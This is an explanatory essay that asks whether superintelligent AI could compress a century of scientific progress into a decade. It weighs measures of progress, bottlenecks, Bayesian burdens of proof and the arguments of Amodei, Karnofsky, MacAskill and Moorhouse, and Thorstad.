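# Could superintelligent AI greatly accelerate science, and what would an argument for it have to show?

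## What the claim says and how scientific progress is measured

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that clearly outperforms the best humans at practically all cognitive work. Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies expect that it would make science and technology advance many times faster. The best-known version of the claim is that superintelligence would deliver a century of progress in a decade, which is a tenfold speed-up lasting ten years. The speed-up is the rate of progress with AI divided by the rate without it, using the past century's average as the rate without AI.

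The claim is about what would happen if superintelligence existed. Someone can accept or reject it whether they expect superintelligence next year or in fifty years.

### From the last invention to the compressed century

The idea is nearly as old as AI research. In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good predicted an "explosion" once people built a machine good enough to design a better one. He expected that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

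Good turned the prediction into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

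Good's argument is about designing machines and covers the rest of science only by implication. In it, he gave no rate of progress and did not address whether discovery needs anything besides intellect, such as laboratories or time. He also thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century. It was not, which is a reason to distrust predicted dates but does not affect his claim about what would follow if the machine were built.

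In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, focused on AI that could automate research. He called this a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which he defined as one or more AI systems that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. He argued that although computers already contribute to innovation, it is still held back by the scarcity of human minds, because the human population grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more copies. He argued that systems narrower than a fully general intelligence would be enough.

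In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that a century of progress in a decade is likely for technology as a whole. To show how fast that would be, they imagined the hundred years after 1925 compressed into ten. Astronauts would then walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. In January 2026 Amodei extended his idea to science and the economy in general, according to Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?*

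### Which AI the claim assumes

People who disagree about the claim are sometimes imagining different machines. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), he meant an intellect far superior to humanity's in all practical domains, including scientific creativity and general wisdom.

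*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets an even higher bar. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Anyone who grants that such a system exists has already granted a tenfold gain in speed on individual problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in an interview covered by Windows Central in *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge* (2024). He said that if scientific progress tripled or rose tenfold, it would feel to him like superintelligence had arrived. If that is what the word means, the claim that superintelligence would accelerate science is true by definition and uninformative. The question needs a definition based on cognitive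 performance alone, which leaves the pace of science open.

As of December 2026, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. AI agents also carry out long tasks on their own, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a 500,000-line program translated into another programming language in under two weeks. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Superintelligence is already here, today* that such systems already count as superintelligence, even though their abilities are uneven. They do not yet meet the stricter definition. Genewein and colleagues judge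 current models superhuman in many respects but not general enough, and nobody has shown that AI outperforms the best people at all kinds of research.

### How broad, how large and how long

Even with the machine settled, "AI would greatly accelerate science" can mean quite different things.

The two best-known versions of the claim differ in breadth, so one could prove true and the other false. Amodei's original claim is about medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse's is about average progress across fields, and they say outright that a century of progress in a decade could happen with no progress at all in medicine, provided that enough other fields moved fast. They expect the largest gains where researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and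 drug development.

Accelerations that count as "great" also differ widely in size. Altman's threefold speed-up would yield thirty years of progress in a decade, Amodei's tenfold speed-up would yield a hundred, and a hundredfold speed-up would yield a thousand. Evidence for a modest speed-up gives little support for a large one, because an obstacle that hardly matters at twice the present pace may prevent a tenfold increase.

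Duration matters just as much, though headlines tend to leave it out. Making a century of progress in a decade requires a lasting increase in the rate. A tenfold rate that lasted one year and then fell back to normal would give nineteen years of progress over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how such a burst could happen in AI research. The first automated researchers might double the performance of the next generation, which might then improve its successor by only 50%, and so on until the gains died away.

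### What to count

Scientific progress has no single measure. The candidates range from what researchers produce to how their work affects everyone else, and each has a known flaw.

Counting papers is the easiest way to measure scientific progress, but probably the worst. According to Genewein and colleagues, an AI system can now produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, so the number of papers could rise tenfold with little increase in knowledge. Solved problems are better evidence, since a proof either works or fails, but counting them requires an agreed list of open problems, which many sciences lack.

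Tracking a technology's performance over time gives a cleaner measure of progress. For example, computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues. But such a measure covers only one technology and doesn't show how much effort each improvement took.

Health outcomes are closer to what most people want from science. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years in the twentieth century, by Amodei's figures. But health responds slowly to discoveries, and it also depends on income, sanitation and access to doctors.

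Economists usually prefer total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. MacAskill and Moorhouse put its normal growth at 1.25% a year for their calculations. At that rate, productivity multiplies by about three and a half in a century. The same increase in a decade would take growth of about 13% a year. The measure covers the whole economy, but a discovery affects it only once businesses put it to use, so a theorem with no application never counts. MacAskill and Moorhouse's case is somewhat inconsistent here, because their description of the past century's progress includes quantum theory, moral philosophy and feminism, while their calculation tracks productivity.

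AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much the choice of measure matters. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods, at their current rate, would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one. Measured by protein structures, science ran about 80 times faster that year. Cancer death rates, which Amodei notes have been falling by about 2% a year for decades, would have shown nothing unusual, because trials in people often take years and a newly predicted structure could not become a treatment within the year. Productivity figures would not have reflected the advance either, since few firms could have sold anything based on the new structures so soon.

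Counting structures surely overstates the gain. A predicted shape does not explain why a protein folds as it does, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it lacks some of the detail that drug designers need. The mortality figures understate the gain, because they leave out knowledge that may prove useful ten years later. The evidence from 2026 is similarly split. In *A golden age of science is coming*, published that October, Smith saw signs of a speed-up in science but thought it far too early to tell how much AI would add to productivity growth.

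### One project sooner, or more projects at once

"Faster" science can mean that a given project takes less time from start to finish, which is speed in the strict sense, or that more projects finish each year, which is throughput.

Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop. Researchers spend two of those years thinking and eight waiting for cells to grow, animals to age and patients to respond. If AI reduced the thinking time to zero, the treatment would still take eight years, so development would be only 1.25 times as fast. Now suppose the same AI lets researchers run ten times as many such projects side by side, and there are enough laboratories and volunteers for all of them. Ten times as many treatments would eventually arrive each year, although the first would still take eight years.

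This distinction explains an apparent inconsistency in Amodei's essay. Amodei doubts that AI could produce 100 years of biological progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which is at least as high an average rate. His reason is that experiments involve a delay that intelligence cannot remove, and researchers must repeat some of them several times to learn what they cannot deduce. After that delay, a very large number of projects could finish together.

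Some research can easily be split into parts that are done at the same time. Smith describes a project in which OpenAI set thousands of AI agents to work on data from the mouse brain, with each agent examining the effects of disrupting one gene. The research team estimated that people examining the disruptions one at a time would have needed months to a year. The proposed mechanisms have not yet been tested experimentally. Running many agents at once helps much less when each step depends on the result of the one before. How much of science is serial in this way is an empirical question. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent of one another, which is a large part of why he expects so much from AI.

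### Duplication, depletion and bottlenecks

If AI supplied the equivalent of ten times as many researchers, progress would not automatically go ten times as fast, for three separate reasons.

The duplication effect is the progress lost when researchers working in parallel repeat some of each other's work. Two teams may pursue the same result without knowing it, or a new team may take up a question that overlaps with one already being studied. Economists call this "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, conservatively in their view, that a hundred times the research effort over a year would yield about thirty times the progress. AI researchers that shared everything they learned might waste less effort than people do, but that is a guess about how they would organise themselves.

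Depletion, by contrast, depends on how much people have already discovered, regardless of how many are working now. Researchers tend to find the easier things first, so each further advance takes more effort. Economists compare this to "fishing out" a pond. Smith illustrates it with the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange's remark that there is only one system of the world to establish. A field that moves ten times faster also uses up its easy discoveries ten times faster, so research effort would have to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

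A bottleneck is a step or an input that limits overall progress however much everything else improves. Amodei compares it to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, named this as the weakest point in his own argument. AI might automate 99% of research and progress could still be limited by the last 1%, for instance if AI could propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulatory approval. Unlike duplication, which shrinks the return on extra effort, a severe bottleneck can reduce that return almost to nothing. Particle physics may already have such a bottleneck, because physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator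 built sooner.

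## How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs, and what this one must establish

Many people's first response to the idea of a century of progress in a decade is that it is too wild to believe without very good arguments. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how good the arguments have to be. Philosophers and mathematicians took up this question in the eighteenth century, when arguing about miracles.

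### From miracles to odds

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), started from the rule that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence. He thought people trust witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something very unusual, experience also counts against the report, so a careful listener has to weigh the witness's reliability against how unusual the event is. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If somebody told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that this had happened or that the person was lying or mistaken.

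Hume's example of an Indian prince fits AI better than miracles do. The prince refused to believe the first reports he heard about frost, and Hume thought he reasoned correctly, although the reports were true. Frost did not contradict the prince's experience, but it was unlike anything in it, so he needed very strong testimony. Nobody has experienced what superintelligence would do to science, so history cannot directly contradict the claim that it would greatly accelerate progress. On Hume's account, though, such an unfamiliar claim still needs strong support.

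The French mathematician Laplace wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902) that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs. He reasoned that a witness may deceive or be deceived, and that these explanations become more probable as the event becomes less probable. The astronomer Carl Sagan's 1979 book *Broca's Brain* popularized the modern wording, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Sagan was discussing claims such as levitation and visits by alien spacecraft. He never defined "extraordinary", as the geologist David Deming complained in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016).

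Probability theory supplies a definition. The prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them, with probabilities written as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An extraordinary claim is one with a low prior, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. Two people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the conclusion because their priors differ. If the evidence favours a claim by 100 to 1, someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against ends at 10 to 1 against, while someone who started at 10 to 1 against ends at 10 to 1 in favour.

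The rule also shows how much weight to give testimony. Hume counted a witness's interest in the matter as a reason for suspicion, and Amodei and Altman both run companies that sell AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the head of such a company would predict a great acceleration with 90% probability if one were coming and with 60% probability if it were not. The prediction would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Ten such predictions would be only slightly stronger evidence than one, because the people making them share the same incentives. Their arguments don't need to be discounted in this way, because a reader can check an argument without trusting the person who made it.

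### An illustration, and how far the answer moves

Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that history contains two great accelerations, the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution, both within the past 10,000 years, or about 1,000 decades. The prior probability of a great acceleration in any one decade is then 1 in 500. Those are odds of 1 to 499, so the evidence would have to favour the claim by about 500 to 1 to bring it to even odds, and by about 4,500 to 1 to bring it to 90% confidence.

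A burden of 500 to 1 is heavy but quite possible to meet. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide, recommends taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition and make the strength of evidence easier to judge. In those terms, 500 is about nine doublings. Nine heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by 512 to 1, and most people would start to doubt the coin well before the ninth toss. The burden is harder to meet with arguments about AI because they often rest on shared assumptions and so aren't independent as coin tosses are, which means that nine essays repeating one argument count for little more than one essay.

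The choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to set the prior, matters more than the arithmetic. Laplace saw that whether an event counts as extraordinary depends on how people sort the possibilities. Drawing the only white ball from an urn of a million balls is exactly as improbable as drawing the number 475,813 from a million numbers. The white ball seems extraordinary because people divide the balls into white and black, while the number seems ordinary because nobody puts it in a class of its own.

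He also gave a rule for events that have always gone the same way. After *n* repetitions, the probability of one more is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the probability of a break in the pattern is 1/(*n* + 2). The table uses this rule where the count of past cases is zero.

| Reference class | Prior for the next decade | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Two accelerations in 1,000 decades since farming began | 1 in 500 | about 500 |
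| The same two in the 30,000 decades since anatomically modern humans appeared | 1 in 15,000 | about 15,000 |
| No further acceleration in roughly 25 decades since the Industrial Revolution began | 1 in 27 | 26 |
| No tenfold speed-up completed within a single decade in 1,000 decades | 1 in 1,002 | about 1,000 |

Each row is defensible. Counting from the start of farming makes the rate look higher, because the count begins with a success. Counting from when people first appeared includes a very long period with few people and almost no accumulating technology. The last row is closest to the claim as its supporters state it, since farming and industry both took far longer than ten years to transform the world. The required evidence ranges from 26 to 1 up to 15,000 to 1, and the mathematics doesn't determine which row is right.

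Laplace took 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds of another at 1,826,214 to 1. But he added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise. People count past cases when they don't know how something works, but anyone who does know should rely mainly on that knowledge, whether it makes the event more or less probable.

Deming goes further and would not call the claim extraordinary at all, because he thinks the word applies only where many observations support the exact opposite. People had watched heavy objects fall throughout history, but that was no evidence against aeroplanes, because stones have no engines or wings. By the same reasoning, a thousand decades without superintelligence would be no evidence about a decade with it. But Deming takes this too far when he argues that earlier failures to produce cold fusion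 stop counting as soon as one detail of the apparatus changes. By that rule, the failure of every past perpetual-motion machine would be no evidence against a new design. It seems better to count past cases in proportion to how closely they resemble the new one, which would make ordinary decades weak evidence about a decade with superintelligence, since they resemble it rather little.

### What changes if superintelligence exists

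The priors in the table combine the chance that something powerful enough to transform science arrives in a given decade with the chance that it then does so. The claim at issue concerns only the second chance. Suppose a random decade had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing superintelligence, and superintelligence were certain to accelerate science. The prior for acceleration by that route would still be only 1 in 1,000. The whole event can therefore have a tiny prior even if the conditional claim is certain, so the requirement for 500 to 1 evidence does not apply to the conditional claim.

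The claim still carries some burden of proof, because no past case involved superintelligence and the closest comparisons point in different directions. Past growth in research effort is discouraging. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more labour and money on them. The long-run pattern in which more people produced more ideas, which supported more people, is more encouraging. Someone who weighed both might initially give the claim a probability of 1 in 10 or 1 in 3, though these are guesses. At 1 in 10, the evidence would have to favour the claim by 9 to 1 to make it as likely as not.

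### Karnofsky's four angles

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky suggested that the "too wild" reaction usually rests on a simple view of the matter that makes the claim improbable. For instance, a founder's claim that a start-up will become the next Google seems improbable because most start-ups don't. He examined several such views of his own forecasts for PASTA, his term for AI that could automate research. He gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

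One objection is that few centuries can be special. Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another. If humanity's past and future together span 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, the prior probability that any one of them is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky answered that people living now are plainly not at a random point in that span. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old, and the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. If a civilization that will spread across the galaxy is likely to start within the next 100,000 years, the chance that it starts in a given century is about 1 in 1,000. He admitted that his own figure was still about a hundred times higher than this prior.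 But that comparison is for a claim about spreading across the galaxy. A century of scientific progress in a decade is a much smaller event and would not require this century to be the most important of all.

The short history of AI research gives a milder prior. Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, had tried to forecast human-level general AI almost entirely from how long people had been trying and how much effort they had spent. The method extends Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of another sunrise from the number of past ones, but counts years of failure instead of sunrises. Organised work on AI began only in 1956, so the coming decades would contain a large share of all the effort ever made, and success in them is less improbable than it would be after thousands of years of failure. The report's best guesses for the probability of human-level general AI were 8% by 2036,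 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Moving the start date back to the beginning of civilization changed these estimates less than one might expect, provided that the method counted researchers' time or computing power instead of years.

Karnofsky called these figures lower than his own "but not much lower". Raising a probability from 13% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7, and raising it from 20% to two-thirds takes a ratio of 8. Both require substantial evidence, but far less than a ratio of 500 would. They also concern only the arrival of the machine, not whether automating research would be enough.

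The record of economic growth bears more directly on the effects PASTA would have. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, whereas PASTA might lead to growth of 100% a year or more. Karnofsky thought it reasonable to object that the world does not usually change so fast, especially in response to forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. He replied that growth looks steady only over the past two centuries, and that over the whole of history it has mostly accelerated. One model that projects this acceleration forward predicts growth above 30% a year by some time between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky acknowledged that the model fits the Industrial Revolution poorly, and that economists dispute whether growth accelerated smoothly or moved through distinct eras.

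Other projections of this kind have a poor record. Thorstad recalls a well-known model from 1960 in which world population, then growing ever faster, would become infinite by 2026. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) cite the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from coal production that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Both dates have now passed. The economic record is good evidence that the growth rate can change greatly, but we can learn very little from such curves about when it will next change or what would cause it.

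The last of the four angles is past hype, which would weaken new forecasts of human-level AI if technologists had always said it was near. The history that Karnofsky relied on, another Open Philanthropy study, found one clear peak of excessive optimism, from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Karnofsky concluded that one period of overconfidence was no reason to place a massive burden of proof on careful estimates made decades later. That seems right for estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, but past hype doesn't test the conditional claim that superintelligent AI would greatly accelerate science, because nobody had such an AI.

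Karnofsky's dates are from 2021, well before the AI systems of 2026, and are now mainly of historical interest. They were not extreme for their time. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of highly cited AI researchers, which Thorstad mentions, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Karnofsky gave a 50% chance by 2060 and went no higher than two-thirds for the whole century.

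He also objected more generally to treating a claim's wildness as an argument against it. Some people, at some time, presumably do live in the most important century, and a way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it is suspect. This is a good objection to rejecting all such claims outright, but a much weaker one to giving them a low prior, which sufficiently strong evidence can overcome.

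### Thorstad's case that the burden is unmet

Thorstad argues that defenders of the singularity hypothesis, or "intelligence explosion", have not come close to meeting their burden of proof. On this hypothesis, AI systems improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, and he thinks the claim that intelligence will grow this fast easily qualifies. In a model of Bostrom's that he discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity as month 18 nears. Thorstad writes that defenders need many excellent reasons to think such growth will really happen, and that showing it is physically possible, or that a few considerations point towards it, is not enough.

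Besides the low prior, he points to depletion, bottlenecks and the limits of resources and physical laws. He adds that intelligence seems to grow far more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad then examines the positive arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent systems. His example was the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in intelligence over the average person led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of a field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries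 may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. Bostrom's model assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He based this partly on the steady improvement of computer chips, which he supposed took roughly constant effort, when the effort in fact grew enormously.

These are strong criticisms of the arguments that Thorstad considers. But his general case lists the low prior and the obstacles to growth as separate reasons for doubt. If the prior is low because fast growth usually runs into such obstacles, he has counted part of the evidence twice. He also doesn't give a number for the prior, so a defender can't tell how much evidence would be enough.

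Thorstad's argument is about self-improvement, and he sets aside weaker economic claims about AI, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. A tenfold speed-up of science lasting ten years does not require intelligence to grow without limit. Superintelligence could come from a brief burst that carried AI past the best human researchers and then stopped, or from slow progress over several decades. Anyone who grants that superintelligence exists has granted the part he most disputes. But harder discoveries, bottlenecks and scarce resources, the obstacles he raises, affect chemistry and medicine as well as AI. He concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. A large part of the disagreement is whether a century of progress falls within that range.

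### Does a ceiling need an argument too?

Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. Some transformationalists think this change is inevitable, and others think it is only probable. To justify believing that human-level general AI is on the horizon, Fisher and Severini write, both groups of transformationalists must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and that people could recognise it, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Those who call the outcome inevitable must be certain of all this, and Fisher and Severini compare such certainty to faith.

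They also give little weight to polls of experts. Bostrom's 2014 book relied on surveys of AI researchers. One of these had a response rate of 31% and drew about two-thirds of its respondents from conferences the pollsters had organised. People who attend such conferences and answer such surveys probably already took the idea seriously, so their agreement has a low likelihood ratio.

The list fits a forecast made by extending a trend. It fits the conditional claim less well, because that claim already assumes superintelligence is feasible, and because nobody derives a tenfold speed-up by extending the present trend. The claim is that the trend would break for a stated reason, so an argument for it must show that the reason is sufficient, rather than that history is regular.

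Sceptics can take on the same burden of proof. Many of them hold that growth follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted one to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at around 72% of the population. In the United States it now stands at about 92%. Fisher and Severini point out that this was a comparatively easy case, since a percentage has a natural maximum, and that applying S-curves to the whole of history deserves as much scrutiny as applying exponentials does. Modis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known believer in exponential progress, have argued about this for years. Kurzweil thinks they differ only over how long the curves will take to flatten.

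How much a sceptic has to show depends on what the sceptic claims. A sceptic who says the case is unproven only has to explain what the argument is missing. One who thinks a great speed-up is improbable because such things are rare has to defend the choice of cases used for comparison. But a sceptic who says superintelligence could never more than double the pace of science is making a definite claim about an unfamiliar situation, and has to explain what would prevent a larger speed-up.

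An argument of the required kind exists for algorithms. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but to apply it to science, a sceptic would have to identify the tenth that cannot speed up and show that researchers could not shrink it, work around it or do without it. The sceptic's burden is lighter than the optimist's in one respect, because a single firm bottleneck would be enough to rule out a large speed-up, while the optimist has to deal with every bottleneck.

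### The six steps

A full argument for a century of progress in a decade, across science and technology as a whole, has to establish six things:

1. **AI can do nearly all research tasks.** Research includes choosing problems, designing and running experiments, and noticing that an instrument has gone wrong, as well as proving theorems and writing code. Superintelligence covers the cognitive part by definition but not the physical part.
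2. **Research effort grows enough.** Because of duplication, tenfold is too little. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of that loss, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 times the effort, even before allowing for depletion.
3. **Researchers can shorten experiments, run them in parallel or replace them.** Otherwise they would spend most of the decade waiting for results.
4. **Compute, energy, laboratories and money suffice.** The AI needs chips and electricity, and its ideas need equipment and materials to test them.
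5. **Discovery does not get harder as fast as effort grows.** This has to remain true through a whole century's worth of discoveries, including the last and presumably hardest of them.
6. **People or machines can check the results, absorb them and spread them over all fields.** A thousand correct papers that nobody can tell apart from a million wrong ones do not add up to progress.

Suppose that each of the six steps has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Laplace warned about this effect with the example of a story passed through twenty witnesses in turn. If each witness is 90% reliable, the chance that the story arrives intact is below one in eight. For all six steps to have an even chance of holding, each needs a probability of about 89%. For them to have a 90% chance, each needs more than 98%.

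The 26% should be read as an illustration of how doubts accumulate, not as an estimate. The number of steps depends partly on how the argument is presented. Someone who split each step in two and gave each half 80% would get 7% for the same claim. An opponent could lower the probability of a sceptic's argument that progress must stall in the same way, by dividing it into enough steps.

The steps are not independent either. Laplace explained that when one event affects another, the probability of both is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. An AI that could do nearly all research tasks would probably also be good at designing cheaper experiments, building more efficient chips and checking proofs. If the first step has an 80% chance, and each of the five later steps has a 95% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the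 chance that all six hold is 62%. Other connections between the steps lower that chance. Running many more experiments in parallel uses up laboratories and money, and a faster pace exhausts the easy discoveries sooner. If we know only that each step separately has an 80% chance, the chance that all six hold could be anything from zero to 80%.

Several of the steps can also succeed in more than one way. A researcher who can't make cells grow faster may still be able to run a thousand cultures at once, or to predict the outcome without growing any. And a step can partly succeed. If laboratories turned out to be scarcer than optimists hope, the speed-up might be fourfold instead of tenfold.

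Weaker versions of the claim need less evidence. Mathematics could advance ten times faster with few experiments or laboratories, if AI had enough computing power and somebody could check and use the proofs. Amodei's claim about medicine depends heavily on shortening experiments or running more of them, but it doesn't require progress to spread to every other field. Making all of science three times faster would still require a much weaker form of each of the six steps. With the same allowance for duplication, and again leaving out depletion, it would take about four and a half times the present research effort, instead of the 23 times needed for a tenfold speed-up.

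## The case for a tenfold speed-up or more

The two fullest arguments for a century of progress in a decade start from different evidence. Amodei, a biologist before he ran an AI company, reasons from how the great discoveries in biology came about. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start from an equation economists use to relate research effort to technological progress. They calculate what would follow if AI effort kept growing at even a fraction of its recent rate.

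### Returns to intelligence

Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It has no body, but it can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials, operating laboratory robots and telling human assistants which experiments to run. He thinks it would be impossible for such an AI to solve every scientific problem within seconds or days, because somebody would still have to build hardware and wait for experiments. But he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress, so he finds it equally implausible that the AI would add very little because data and social obstacles already limit progress.

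To find a position between the two, Amodei borrows from economics the idea of marginal return, which is the extra output from adding a little more of one input while everything else stays the same. He suggests asking about the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter would help with a given task and how soon.

He lists five factors that can keep this return low. The first is the speed of the outside world, since experiments take time and often have to follow one another. The second is missing data, as in particle physics. The third is that some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting each other, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power would extend the forecast only slightly. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Amodei thinks regulation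 or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. The fifth is physical laws, which set limits that no amount of intelligence can remove, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

In his account, only the physical laws are absolute limits. Given time, AI could develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, build the bigger accelerator, or help reform the trial system. He therefore expects other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve heavily at first and less over time.

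This also explains why his forecast is more modest than those of people who expect an intelligence explosion. He thinks AI will probably be used to build better AI, but that this will matter less than many suppose, because extra intelligence has diminishing returns once other factors limit progress.

### From one great discovery a year to ten

Many biologists doubt that AI will transform their field because they think it can analyse data but cannot produce better data. Amodei answers that they are imagining a data-analysis tool, whereas he means a virtual biologist that does the whole job, including running experiments and inventing new ways to measure things.

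He then argues that a tiny number of major discoveries, about one a year by his estimate, may account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are techniques for measuring or altering living things precisely. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, genome sequencing, better microscopes, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Such techniques are powerful because they reduce two of his limiting factors, poor data and complexity.

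Amodei believes that many more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. Ten a year for five to ten years would be 50 to 100 discoveries, as many as biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years. That is the whole derivation of the "compressed 21st century". The factor of ten is his guess, and he supports it with observations about past discoveries:

- A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck or long searches.
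- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general.
- Other scientists often failed to support promising work, as happened with mRNA vaccines.
- Successful projects were often cheap or started as afterthoughts, so large budgets were not what made the difference.

These observations suggest that ingenuity is scarce, but each has another possible explanation. Scientists who succeed once attract money, equipment and good students, which makes a second success easier. Where colleagues withheld support, somebody already had the idea, so the shortage was of willingness to back it rather than of ingenuity.

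The history of CRISPR also supports Amodei less than his summary of it suggests. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that bacteria use them as an immune defence until 2007, and the gene-editing method followed in 2012. Most of those 25 years therefore went into finding out what the sequences did. Better scientists would probably have shortened that period, but the decisive clue came from comparing the sequences with DNA databases, which were still very small in 1987.

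If major discoveries drive half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, biology as a whole speeds up by a factor of 5.5. A tenfold speed-up also requires faster progress in the routine work that turns discoveries into knowledge and treatments. Amodei assumes that this work mostly follows from the discoveries. Even at 5.5 times the normal rate, a decade would bring 55 years of progress, which is still within his range.

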